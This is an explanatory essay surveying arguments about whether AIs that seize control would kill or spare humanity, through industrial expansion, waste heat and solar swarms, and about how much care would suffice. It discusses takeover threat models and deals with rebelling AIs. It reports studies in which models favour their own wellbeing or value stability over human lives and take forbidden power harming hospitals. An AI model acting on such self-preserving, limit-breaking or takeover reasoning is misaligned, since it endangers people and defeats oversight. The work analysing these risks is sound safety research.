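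Yudkowsky argues that building a lazy AI would not necessarily help either. A lazy AI might decide that building a hard-working successor takes the least effort, or it might change its own code. But an AI that wanted to limit its effects on the world, rather than just save itself effort, would have a reason not to build such a successor.

The argument about messy goals is probably the best of the three, because it does not depend on AI companies making any particular choice. But it also suggests some hope, since an AI with many accidental goals might have one that concerns humans. For this to help humans, that goal would have to outweigh the AI's other uses for the resources, and it would have to be for something humans would recognise as living.

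### Abundance as a reason to share

A more careful argument from abundance concerns how people, companies or states would act before anyone has won control. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technology researcher Drexler (2024) argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes fighting over shares less worthwhile. A "Paretotopian" future is one that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

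Drexler imagines two actors, A and B, who divide a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever A gains, B loses. He then lets the total grow and measures the value to each actor by the logarithm of its holdings, which means every doubling adds the same value.

If each actor starts with half a unit and the total grows by 50 percent, an equal split gives each of them 0.75. If A takes 90 percent instead, A gets 1.35 and B is left with 0.15, much less than it started with, so B has a good reason to fight. On the logarithmic measure, A's gain from taking 90 percent is almost two and a half times its gain from an equal split, so A has a good reason to be greedy.

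If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each actor 500 units. If A takes 90 percent instead, it gets 900 units, but its gain is only about 8.5 percent more valuable to it than under an equal split. B still gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Taking everything would make A's gain only 10 percent more valuable than an equal split would. A therefore does better to share if it thinks an attempt to take everything has more than about a 9 percent chance of failing and leaving it with its original half unit. If the total grew by only 50 percent, sharing would be better only if that chance exceeded 63 percent.

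This is a real advantage of abundance even if A doesn't care about B, but it depends on A having diminishing returns. If A valued every unit equally, it would gamble for all 1,000 units unless its chance of failure was above 50 percent, and increasing the total wouldn't change that.

Drexler notes that his argument treats the decision as a single step that the actors take before the expected growth. Once they have 500 units each, A can double its holdings by taking B's share, and on a logarithmic scale that doubling is worth as much as it was before the growth. An agreement made beforehand would therefore have to hold when the actors are again tempted to take each other's share. Drexler believes that suitable defences can make actors secure even when some have far more resources than others, but he leaves the case for this to other work.

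The argument depends above all on B being able to make A's attempt to take everything fail. In a 2018 talk on the same idea, Drexler explained that greed is risky because other parties will resist, and that each party does best by aiming for a result that looks reasonably fair to the rest. His parties are human institutions, such as the US military and the Communist Party of China, and AI systems provide services to them. If A is instead an AI that has already taken over, and B is a human population that can't resist, the chance of failure is close to zero. Taking everything is then slightly better for A than sharing, even with sharply diminishing returns.

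In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) apply similar reasoning to AIs that might rebel. An AI that values every unit of resources equally, and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, will cooperate only if people offer it more than half the universe. They propose that companies instead train AIs to have steeply diminishing returns to resources. For example, an AI might value wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). This value can never exceed 1, however rich the AI gets, so a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the AI sees a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This passes 0.5 at about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough.

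No offer will persuade an AI to cooperate if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay what they promised. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect their method to fail with extremely powerful AIs, and hope that deals with earlier, weaker AIs will help people align later ones. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy AIs' unintended wants when this is safe and takes few resources, because refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. In both proposals, people still control resources that the AI wants, and they offer them while they could still defeat it.

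In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about stronger AIs. He considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and finds several reasons for it to hold back. People might be able to punish it or move to a rival AI's territory. Even if they can do neither, a patient AI may leave them enough to keep producing things it can take later, much as a ruler who expects to stay in power doesn't ruin the taxpayers. Apart from punishment, these restraints all depend on human output being valuable to the AI. If machines can produce more of the same things with the land and energy that people use, a patient AI has no reason to leave those resources to people.

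## How an indifferent AI's industry could end the food supply

An AI could starve people without wishing them harm, by taking or spoiling what their crops need. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes this argument about AIs that are truly indifferent to humans and to sentient life in general. He acknowledges that the case for expecting everyone to die depends on this indifference, which he does not try to show there.

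Like Yudkowsky, Soares points out that an AI can use both the Sun's energy and Earth's. He thinks Earth's plants and animals contain more energy than an AI would spend collecting it, so it would have reason to harvest them. Even if the AI left them alone, they would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with collectors. Killing people also looks easier to him than guarding forever against their building a rival AI. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, replied in the comments that several superintelligent guards per person would need little energy compared with the people themselves.

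In 2025, Soares repeated on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we "tend to die as a side effect". What would kill people first depends on how the AIs get their energy and how fast their industry grows.

### Land, water and power

Harvests could fail before people lost any farmland. Farming depends on fertiliser factories, pumps, tractors and lorries, and about half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. If AIs took over and diverted gas and electricity to their own factories, yields would fall sharply within a season or two, even with the same soil and sunlight. Much of the remaining food might never reach cities.

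Data centres already compete with people for some of these inputs. According to Scientific American, they will account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030, and local officials have begun to resist new ones because of the land, power and water they use. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* that a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana will draw 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days.

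AI's effect on the food supply is tiny so far. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher 2026) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling. That much water would grow one person's food for five months to a year.

Growth could change this quickly. Suppose AIs run their industry on solar panels that turn 20 percent of the light into electricity. With average sunlight of 175 watts per square metre, panels covering an area equal to all the world's cropland would produce about 550 terawatts, or 29 times today's energy supply. Energy use would reach that level in slightly under five doublings. The AIs would probably start with deserts, which are sunny and need little clearing, but after about eight doublings they would need all the land on Earth. In a market economy they would have to outbid farmers for it, while after a takeover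 they could use it without paying.

### Waste heat

Fusion and fission plants need much less land, but nearly all the energy they release ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the effect from the balance between the energy a planet gains and the energy it radiates away. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a planet that absorbs F watts of sunlight and has an industry releasing Q watts of extra heat warms by

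ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1],

where T is its temperature without the industry.

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If industry released a tenth as much heat, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, the temperature in kelvins would rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), which is 1.024. That is a warming of 6.9 degrees from Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvins (15°C), or 6.1 degrees from 255 kelvins, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space. The extra heat would be 24 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added and 0.04 for the waste heat of today's energy use.

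To release that much heat, industry would have to use about 630 times today's 19 terawatts, which takes 9.3 doublings. That would take a little over nine years if energy use doubled every year, 14 years with the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, and about 220 years at 3 percent annual growth.

These figures assume that the energy comes from sources that would otherwise not release it, such as uranium or the deuterium in seawater. A solar panel on the ground adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. But to supply 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts at 20 percent efficiency, panels would have to cover two-thirds of the planet, including oceans.

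The formula also leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. By standard estimates, these effects would at least double the warming. But the oceans take years to warm, so after nine years of very fast growth the temperature would not yet have risen by the full amount.

Warming of 7 degrees would ruin farming in many hot countries, but people could probably still grow food in places like Canada and Siberia. The bigger danger is continued growth in energy use. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 degrees could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 degrees could make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals. By their formula, warming would reach 12 degrees less than one doubling after the 10 percent level, or about ten months later if energy use doubles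 every year. After roughly two more doublings, the surface would reach about 330 kelvins (57°C), at which the planet may start losing its water to space.

A fuel shortage would not stop this. Drescher calculates that the deuterium in the oceans could release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to run an industry of 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts for about 40 million years.

AIs could cancel the warming by blocking a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and they might want to keep the planet cool for their own machines. But every watt of sunlight they blocked would let them release another watt of waste heat without raising Earth's temperature. An AI that wanted to run as much machinery as possible on Earth would therefore have a reason to block all the sunlight, including the light crops need to grow.

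### Air, oceans and living things

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and much more important threat to Earth's climate than a Dyson swarm. Small changes in the atmosphere can damage harvests. In 1815 the volcano Tambora put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the world by roughly half a degree, and the next year crops failed across much of Europe and New England. An indifferent AI might have little reason to filter the pollution from its mines and factories, since machines don't need clean air and filters use energy. If those mines and factories grew a hundredfold without filters, they could do more damage than Tambora did.

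AI-run industry could ruin the atmosphere without any one AI deciding to do so. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several ways AI technology could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. If a hundred AI-run companies share the same air, each gets the full benefit of its own factories but suffers only a small part of the damage.

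People would probably go hungry long before they ran out of oxygen. Burning every living thing on Earth would use only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air. AIs might have reason to remove the rest because oxygen corrodes metal, but they would have to bind about a million billion tonnes of gas.

The oceans would also last a long time. Extracting deuterium would leave nearly all the water behind, because only about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms are deuterium. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story of an AI takeover. According to *Book review*, a summary on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, the story ends with fusion plants multiplying until Earth is too hot for people and the oceans boil off. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this ending their best guess at what is physically possible. But even if all the heat went into the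 water, an industry releasing as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun would take nearly a thousand years to boil the oceans dry, and farming would have ended long before then.

AIs could also use living things as fuel. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land. All living things contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning them would release around 2 × 10²² joules, or nearly nine days' worth of the sunlight that reaches land.

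That is enough to replace the world's present energy supply for 33 years, so it might be useful to a young AI industry that was short of power. Crops would be among the easiest living things to collect, because they grow in open fields close to roads. The industry in the waste-heat example, however, would burn the whole biosphere in less than three weeks. Living things are also a poor source of raw material, since limestone and similar rocks contain roughly 100,000 times as much carbon. A mature industry would therefore probably destroy the biosphere as a side effect of other activities.

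### Why AIs might use Earth first

Most matter in the solar system is hydrogen and helium in the Sun and Jupiter. Rock and metal, which are more useful for building machines, are much scarcer, and Earth has half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. It also has all the factories, nearly all the refined metal, and short transport routes between them. An AI that wanted a million robots by next year would build them here, because in space it would first have to launch factories or build them there.

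The case for moving to space early is still fairly good. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth, because it is almost never in the dark. Cooling also looks easier than many people assumed, even though machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. New radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for those on the International Space Station, and cooling equipment would make up only 2 to 5 percent of a data centre's total cost. No one has yet used such radiators at the scale of a data centre.

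The main obstacle to putting data centres in orbit is the cost of launch, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 a kilogram. It would have to fall to about $100 before they could compete with data centres on Earth. Another problem is that nobody could replace broken chips. Unless AI transforms the economy first, Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain insignificant until 2030, but thinks they could account for much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s.

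AIs that built their own rockets might move to space sooner, because most of the price of a launch is for the rocket, not the energy. A solar panel that produces 100 watts per kilogram would take about six weeks to generate as much energy as its launch fuel contained. The timing matters for people on Earth because it affects how much the AIs' waste heat warms the planet. If the AIs shifted all further growth to space after five doublings of today's energy use, the warming would be only about a third of a degree. If they waited until after ten doublings, it would be 11 degrees, even without feedbacks.

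Even after building in space, an indifferent AI would keep its mines and power stations on Earth running for as long as they were worth running. Competition could make matters worse by giving AIs a strong reason to use whatever resources were closest. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that grows a few days faster than its rivals can end up with a much larger share of everything.

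### A swarm around the Sun

An industry that kept growing would eventually have to leave Earth, because the planet can't get rid of enough heat. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm. They wanted to show that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy we can reach, and were not writing about AI takeover.

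The proposed swarm consists of thin mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, which focus light on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would supply almost four kilograms of mirror for every square metre of a sphere with that radius. Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where factories turn the material into mirrors. The mirrors then beam back power for more mining.

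Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off Mercury, and that half the material is suitable for building collectors. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so in five years the first square kilometre of panels can lift enough material for roughly 670 square kilometres of mirror. Multiplying the area this way six times is enough to surround the Sun. They also allow five years to process each batch and move it into place, and calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

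The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this calculation in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Heat would certainly be a problem, because if the machines released all their waste heat on Mercury during those four years, its surface would become hotter than the Sun's. Much thinner mirrors would need only about a three-hundredth of Mercury's mass, but at the same pace the work would still melt the surface unless the machines did nearly all the processing in orbit. The work could therefore take much longer than 31 years, even with excellent technology.

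Drescher used the same schedule to work out when Earth would go dark. Sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years, drops by a few percent in year 28, and mostly disappears in the last two or three years, so people might have very little warning from the sunlight itself. Drescher expects the land to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries.

This leaves out the heat from the swarm, which would give off much of the captured energy as infrared radiation. If Earth received two-thirds of its usual energy in this form, its average temperature might be around −20°C or lower, still much warmer than a planet without a Sun. Crops would fail either way, because plants can't grow on infrared light. Stored grain might feed everyone for half a year. Growing enough crops under lamps would take several times the world's present energy supply.

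The AIs could let Earth keep its light in several ways. Drescher considers leaving a permanently empty band in the plane of Earth's orbit, or having collectors move aside whenever they would block the light. Drescher's figures treat the Sun as a point, but because the Sun is wide, both options would give up much more sunlight than Drescher calculates. The table corrects for this and adds a third option, filling the gap with collectors and using mirrors to send Earth its light. The last column multiplies each option's share of sunlight by Arnault's $170 billion, as in Yudkowsky's comparison.

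| How Earth keeps its light | Share of the swarm's energy given up | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently empty band | 0.7 percent | $1.3 billion |
| Gap that follows Earth | 0.0014 percent | $2.3 million |
| No gap, but mirrors send light to Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77, plus the mirrors |

The options that take fewer resources need more upkeep. A collector that orbits at Mercury's distance in the same plane as Earth passes between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days, so it needs sensors and a way to steer or turn edge-on. Drescher points out that collectors would break down and drift into the gap. Even a swarm designed to spare Earth would slowly darken it if the AIs stopped repairing the collectors.

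AIs might build outside Earth's orbit for reasons of their own. Peters found that a swarm of solar cells has to stay fairly cool to work well, and that only a swarm beyond Earth's orbit could stay cool enough while letting life on Earth continue. But a complete sphere at the distance he recommends has about 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, so an indifferent AI whose machines could stand the heat would probably choose the smaller sphere.

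### Taking Earth apart

After Mercury, AIs might want Earth's rock and iron too. Pulling the planet apart against its gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or about a week of the Sun's total output. An industry running on 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would need more than 600 million years to supply that energy, so the AIs would have to build much of a swarm first. Even with one, they would have the same problem with heat as on Mercury, and the work might take many thousands of years. A swarm near the Sun would probably have ended farming long before then, unless its builders deliberately kept Earth lit.

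## How much an AI would have to care

An AI indifferent to humans has no reason to slow its industry for their sake, but one that cared about them even slightly might, because it would lose so little by sparing them. Suppose an AI could get value V from everything it will ever control if it ignored humans, and that sparing them would reduce this value by a fraction f. If the AI values human survival at a fraction c of V, it does better to spare them whenever c is greater than f.

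Christiano guessed in his reply to Soares that f is between one in a billion and one in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many things, such as helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If his range is right, an AI that gives human survival a hundred-millionth of the weight in its values would care at least ten times as much as the threshold requires.

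### Why delay costs more than matter

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is about the sunlight an AI would lose by sparing Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI that meant to spread through the universe would lose far more by starting late. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs could build at full speed until they had enough industry to make shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then resume whatever was making the surface uninhabitable.

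Delay permanently reduces the number of galaxies a probe can reach, because the universe is expanding. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting shortens that radius by one light-year, which shrinks the reachable volume by 3 parts in 16.5 billion. If that volume holds 10 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a year's delay loses about two galaxies, and a one-second delay loses nearly 6,000 stars. Giving humans the Sun permanently would mean giving up only one star, the same loss as a delay of less than a fifth of a millisecond.

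Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth takes the most, sheltering people's bodies takes less, and keeping only scanned minds running on computers takes the least. He estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, and running scanned minds about a trillionth. The table converts his guesses about delay into shares of the reachable universe, except for scanned minds, where it converts the trillionth into a delay.

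| What the AIs keep | Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its oceans and wildlife | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| People in shelters | Under 1 year, probably under 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month |
| Scanned minds only | About 2 days | 10⁻¹² |
| One star for humans, handed over later | None | 10⁻²¹ |

The difference in delay between sheltering people and scanning their minds may be smaller than this. Greenblatt told readers who asked that the two delays seemed comparable, since the AIs would have to round everyone up in either case. The delays also depend on how fast AI-run industry grows. Christiano thinks a delay of a month is more likely than a year. He thinks it would be hours or days if AIs became overwhelmingly powerful almost at once, but he doubts that they will.

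### A share of resources or a number of stars

One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 percent of the pantry with apples. Even if sparing Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the resources an AI can reach, that billionth could be an entire galaxy, and the AI may prefer to use it for something else.

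A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the post imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose this AI as many points as it would gain from 8 million stars. The commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. On the figures above, though, it would wait only about 23 minutes, the delay that would lose it 8 million stars. It would give humans the solar system, but it wouldn't wait a month to build them shelters. To wait that long, it would have to value each living person at about two stars.

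Greenblatt replied that he meant another kind of care, which would lead an AI to spend a billionth of its resources on humans even after it learned how rich it was. An AI might do this, for example, if it valued resources logarithmically. If it maximises a·ln(h) + b·ln(r), where h is its spending on humans and r is its spending on everything else, it will give humans a share of a/(a + b) however much it owns. Greenblatt considers this kind of care fairly natural. He thinks even people with largely utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader answered that people may behave this way, and so may a mind made up of many parts that bargain with one another, but that this is a poor description of a typical AI trained by rewards.

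The objection is serious because the usual argument that an AI would spare humans rests entirely on how small a share of its resources this would take. An AI that values each additional star as much as the last would need to care about living people quite a lot to spare them. The small share is decisive only if the AI's concern for humans remains as strong relative to its other goals as it gains resources, and nobody knows whether training would produce that.

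### Where slight care might come from

Training could leave an AI with a little concern for people even when it fails to produce the AI its developers wanted. Christiano points out that developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are often kind, and that treating people well is a very good strategy for an AI in training. Almost nothing would reduce this concern to zero, since devoting a trillionth of its resources to people would hardly affect how well the AI does anything else.

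Christiano also thinks messy preferences make it more likely that an AI would care slightly about humans, because one of its many tendencies might favour them. If an AI had 100 independent tendencies, each with a 1 percent chance of including some concern for humans, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Humans are the only example we have of intelligent minds with messy preferences, and he believes they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures.

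Yudkowsky traces human kindness to particular circumstances, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of understanding others through empathy. He thinks AIs are very unlikely to develop kindness in this way. Christiano finds this unconvincing because a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, and AI training has circumstances of its own that could also produce kindness. He concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

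Soares mainly doubts that an AI would care about humans in the right way. He thinks few of the very many ways to care about weaker creatures' wishes would leave people with lives they want. For instance, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people might survive the results. The commenter on Redwood Research's site adds that getting an AI to care about humans in the right way would take so much success in alignment that there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI that seized power would be as considerate as today's AIs.

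The AI might also keep humans alive in exchange for something it wants from someone else. It might expect to meet aliens who value humans, or it might take part in acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 percent of his hope to such trades and 40 percent to kindness. A reader replied that whoever offers the most might prefer frozen copies of people, or a zoo, to people who live as they choose. Soares, who posts as So8res, doubts that such a trade is more likely than not, and expects most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death.

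### What current models choose

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) estimated how much language models value human lives and other goods. The models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers calculated the values that best explained those choices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose as if one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States, and as if its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. For each kind of good, the value of N units closely followed the curve a·ln(N) + b. An agent whose total value was a sum of such curves would give each good a fixed share of its resources, which is the kind of care Greenblatt has in mind. But the curves come from answers to hypothetical questions about fairly ordinary quantities, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would value resources on the scale of galaxies.

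Later studies found that such values are unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models similar choices, either with no writing task or while asking them to write a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed across these settings, but for a typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

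Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and checked whether the answers fitted any consistent ranking. Only 60 percent of the sets of choices passed a lenient test, and 13 percent passed a strict one. Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging all of a model's answers produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the separate sets of choices.

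This instability matters less here than it might seem, because a model that gives human lives roughly the weight these choices suggest is millions of times above a threshold of one in a billion, even if exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.5 or 100. The choices may also have little to do with what a model would act on, which is more worrying. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving lives, if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work in 77 percent of comparisons.

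Other experiments have looked at what models do when resources are scarce. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of a model had to keep themselves powered for 13 turns. They could share a battery or take power from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes, though their instructions said that using the grid was forbidden and harmed humans. Some of the 11 models almost never used the grid, while others took power from it up to 36 times in a single run, even when they already had enough to survive. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed models in longer scenarios, including 47 in which human welfare competed with the model's assigned task for limited resources. GPT-5 consistently put people first in about 81 percent of these when given video as well as text, while GPT-4o-mini, given only text, did so in 40 percent.

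Such tests can detect strong care for people, but not very slight care. In the power game, a model that spares the hospitals may be risking its own survival, which is a far greater sacrifice than a billionth of its resources. A model that takes the power when it is desperate could still care far more than the threshold requires. Taking power it doesn't need is more troubling, because the model could have spared the hospitals without giving up anything it needed. Even so, these were short simulations with models that held no real power, so they are weak evidence about a much more capable AI that had already defeated its makers.

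### When slight care is not enough

An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. If an AI discounts the future at a rate r per year, putting everything off by d years loses it a fraction 1 − e^(−rd), or roughly rd, of the future's value. At 1 percent a year, it loses about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, some 55 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would. Greenblatt observes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, and more reason to accept a deal from humans that compensated them quickly.

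*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence about impatience. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows and then flattens. An AI with such a curve would care a good deal about a month's delay to a reward due this year, but hardly at all about the same delay to one due in a million years.

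A race between AIs is probably the most dangerous of these cases, because even patient AIs that care about humans could end up in one. If two equally large AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to shelter people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Even if doubling takes a year, the AI that pauses loses about 3 percent of its holdings, roughly two billion times what a patient AI with no rivals would lose from a month's delay.

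If both AIs paused together, neither would fall behind, and each would again give up almost nothing. Both would therefore benefit from agreeing to pause, provided each could verify that the other had stopped. With dozens of AIs, a single one that refused to stop could push the rest into continuing. This is why Christiano worries most about conflict between AIs. Soares expects one AI to win so quickly that a long fight over resources never starts. That would remove the pressure to race, but people would then depend on the goals of a single AI.

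Slight care could also fail because the AI never acts on it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Greenblatt thinks a similar failure is possible for AIs, but unlikely. The reader who raised the peaches pointed out that saving humans takes many steps, and that an AI with only a weak preference could change its mind at any of them. If it had a 90 percent chance of carrying on at each of 50 steps, its chance of finishing would be about 0.5 percent.

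An AI might also care about something that resembles humans but is not them. Soares expects a weak preference about humans to become distorted, so that something other than the people alive now would satisfy it best. One reader compared this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy. The commenter on Redwood Research's site imagined crude simulated humans who constantly praise the AI's work. Christiano replies that people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, and that a better-designed cow-shaped object would not satisfy that concern. An AI could have the same kind of concern for actual people, but its developers can't yet make sure that it does.

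The threshold of a billionth applies only once an AI has secured its power. During a takeover, killing people might improve the AI's chances of winning. If it improved those chances by even one in ten thousand, an AI that valued human survival at a billionth of its prospects would kill people. Only a much stronger concern for human survival, close to one of the AI's main aims, would prevent these deaths.

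### Estimates of how many people would die

Several writers have estimated probabilities based on these considerations. Their estimates are all personal judgements about events that have never happened, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". The estimates still help show which assumptions matter most.

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs which take over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, whether from care or from payment. He sees about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for reasons such as impatience or a race. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He lowers the remaining 30 percent to about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, because the motive might be strong or the AIs might not want to expand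 quickly. He adds two other causes of death, which the table shows.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

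If we treat the causes as independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds this to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. Expected deaths therefore come to about half of everyone alive.

He later became less optimistic in the comments. He gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on humans. He gave a 75 percent chance that other parties would offer them enough to do so, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84 percent, almost the same as his original 85. Much of his optimism depends on these trading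 partners, whom nobody has ever observed. Without them, the chance of a motive would be only 35 percent, and the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough would fall from 68 percent to 28.

The commenter on Redwood Research's site accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that an AI would care slightly about people, including care given in exchange for something, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. About 1 percent of that comes from training and most of the rest from possible dealings with aliens. Using this figure in Greenblatt's first step lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people from industrial expansion to between 8 and 12 percent. Soares does not offer a competing series of estimates. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he wasn't sure he would put more than 90 percent confidence in his view that an AI's care would not extend to actual people.

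In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin gives the highest detailed estimate, that about 89 percent of people would die in expectation if AIs took over. He thinks people would fight back rather than wait while factories made Earth uninhabitable, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that a takeover is unlikely to kill only about half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

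Any account in which people die only as a side effect does leave out human resistance. But Greenblatt's figure of half is an average over many outcomes, so it is compatible with nearly everyone living or nearly everyone dying. He also notes that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI may not.

Levin's 89 percent also depends on what counts as a takeover. Over all possible futures, he gives a 29 percent chance that humans die out or that only a tiny number survive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent do. He doesn't explain how he gets from these figures to 89 percent, but they produce it if takeovers make up exactly the 37 percent of futures in which more than 1 percent of people die, and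 if half of all people die in the middle group ((29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89). On that reading, an AI that seized control but left almost everyone alive would not count as having taken over, which pushes the estimate up.

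## What human work would be worth

In a market economy without an AI takeover, people without savings live on their wages. Economists disagree about whether those wages would still buy enough food once machines can do everything more cheaply. Much of the disagreement is about how tightly land, energy or some other fixed factor would limit production.

### Gains from trade

Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to Ricardo. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

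| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
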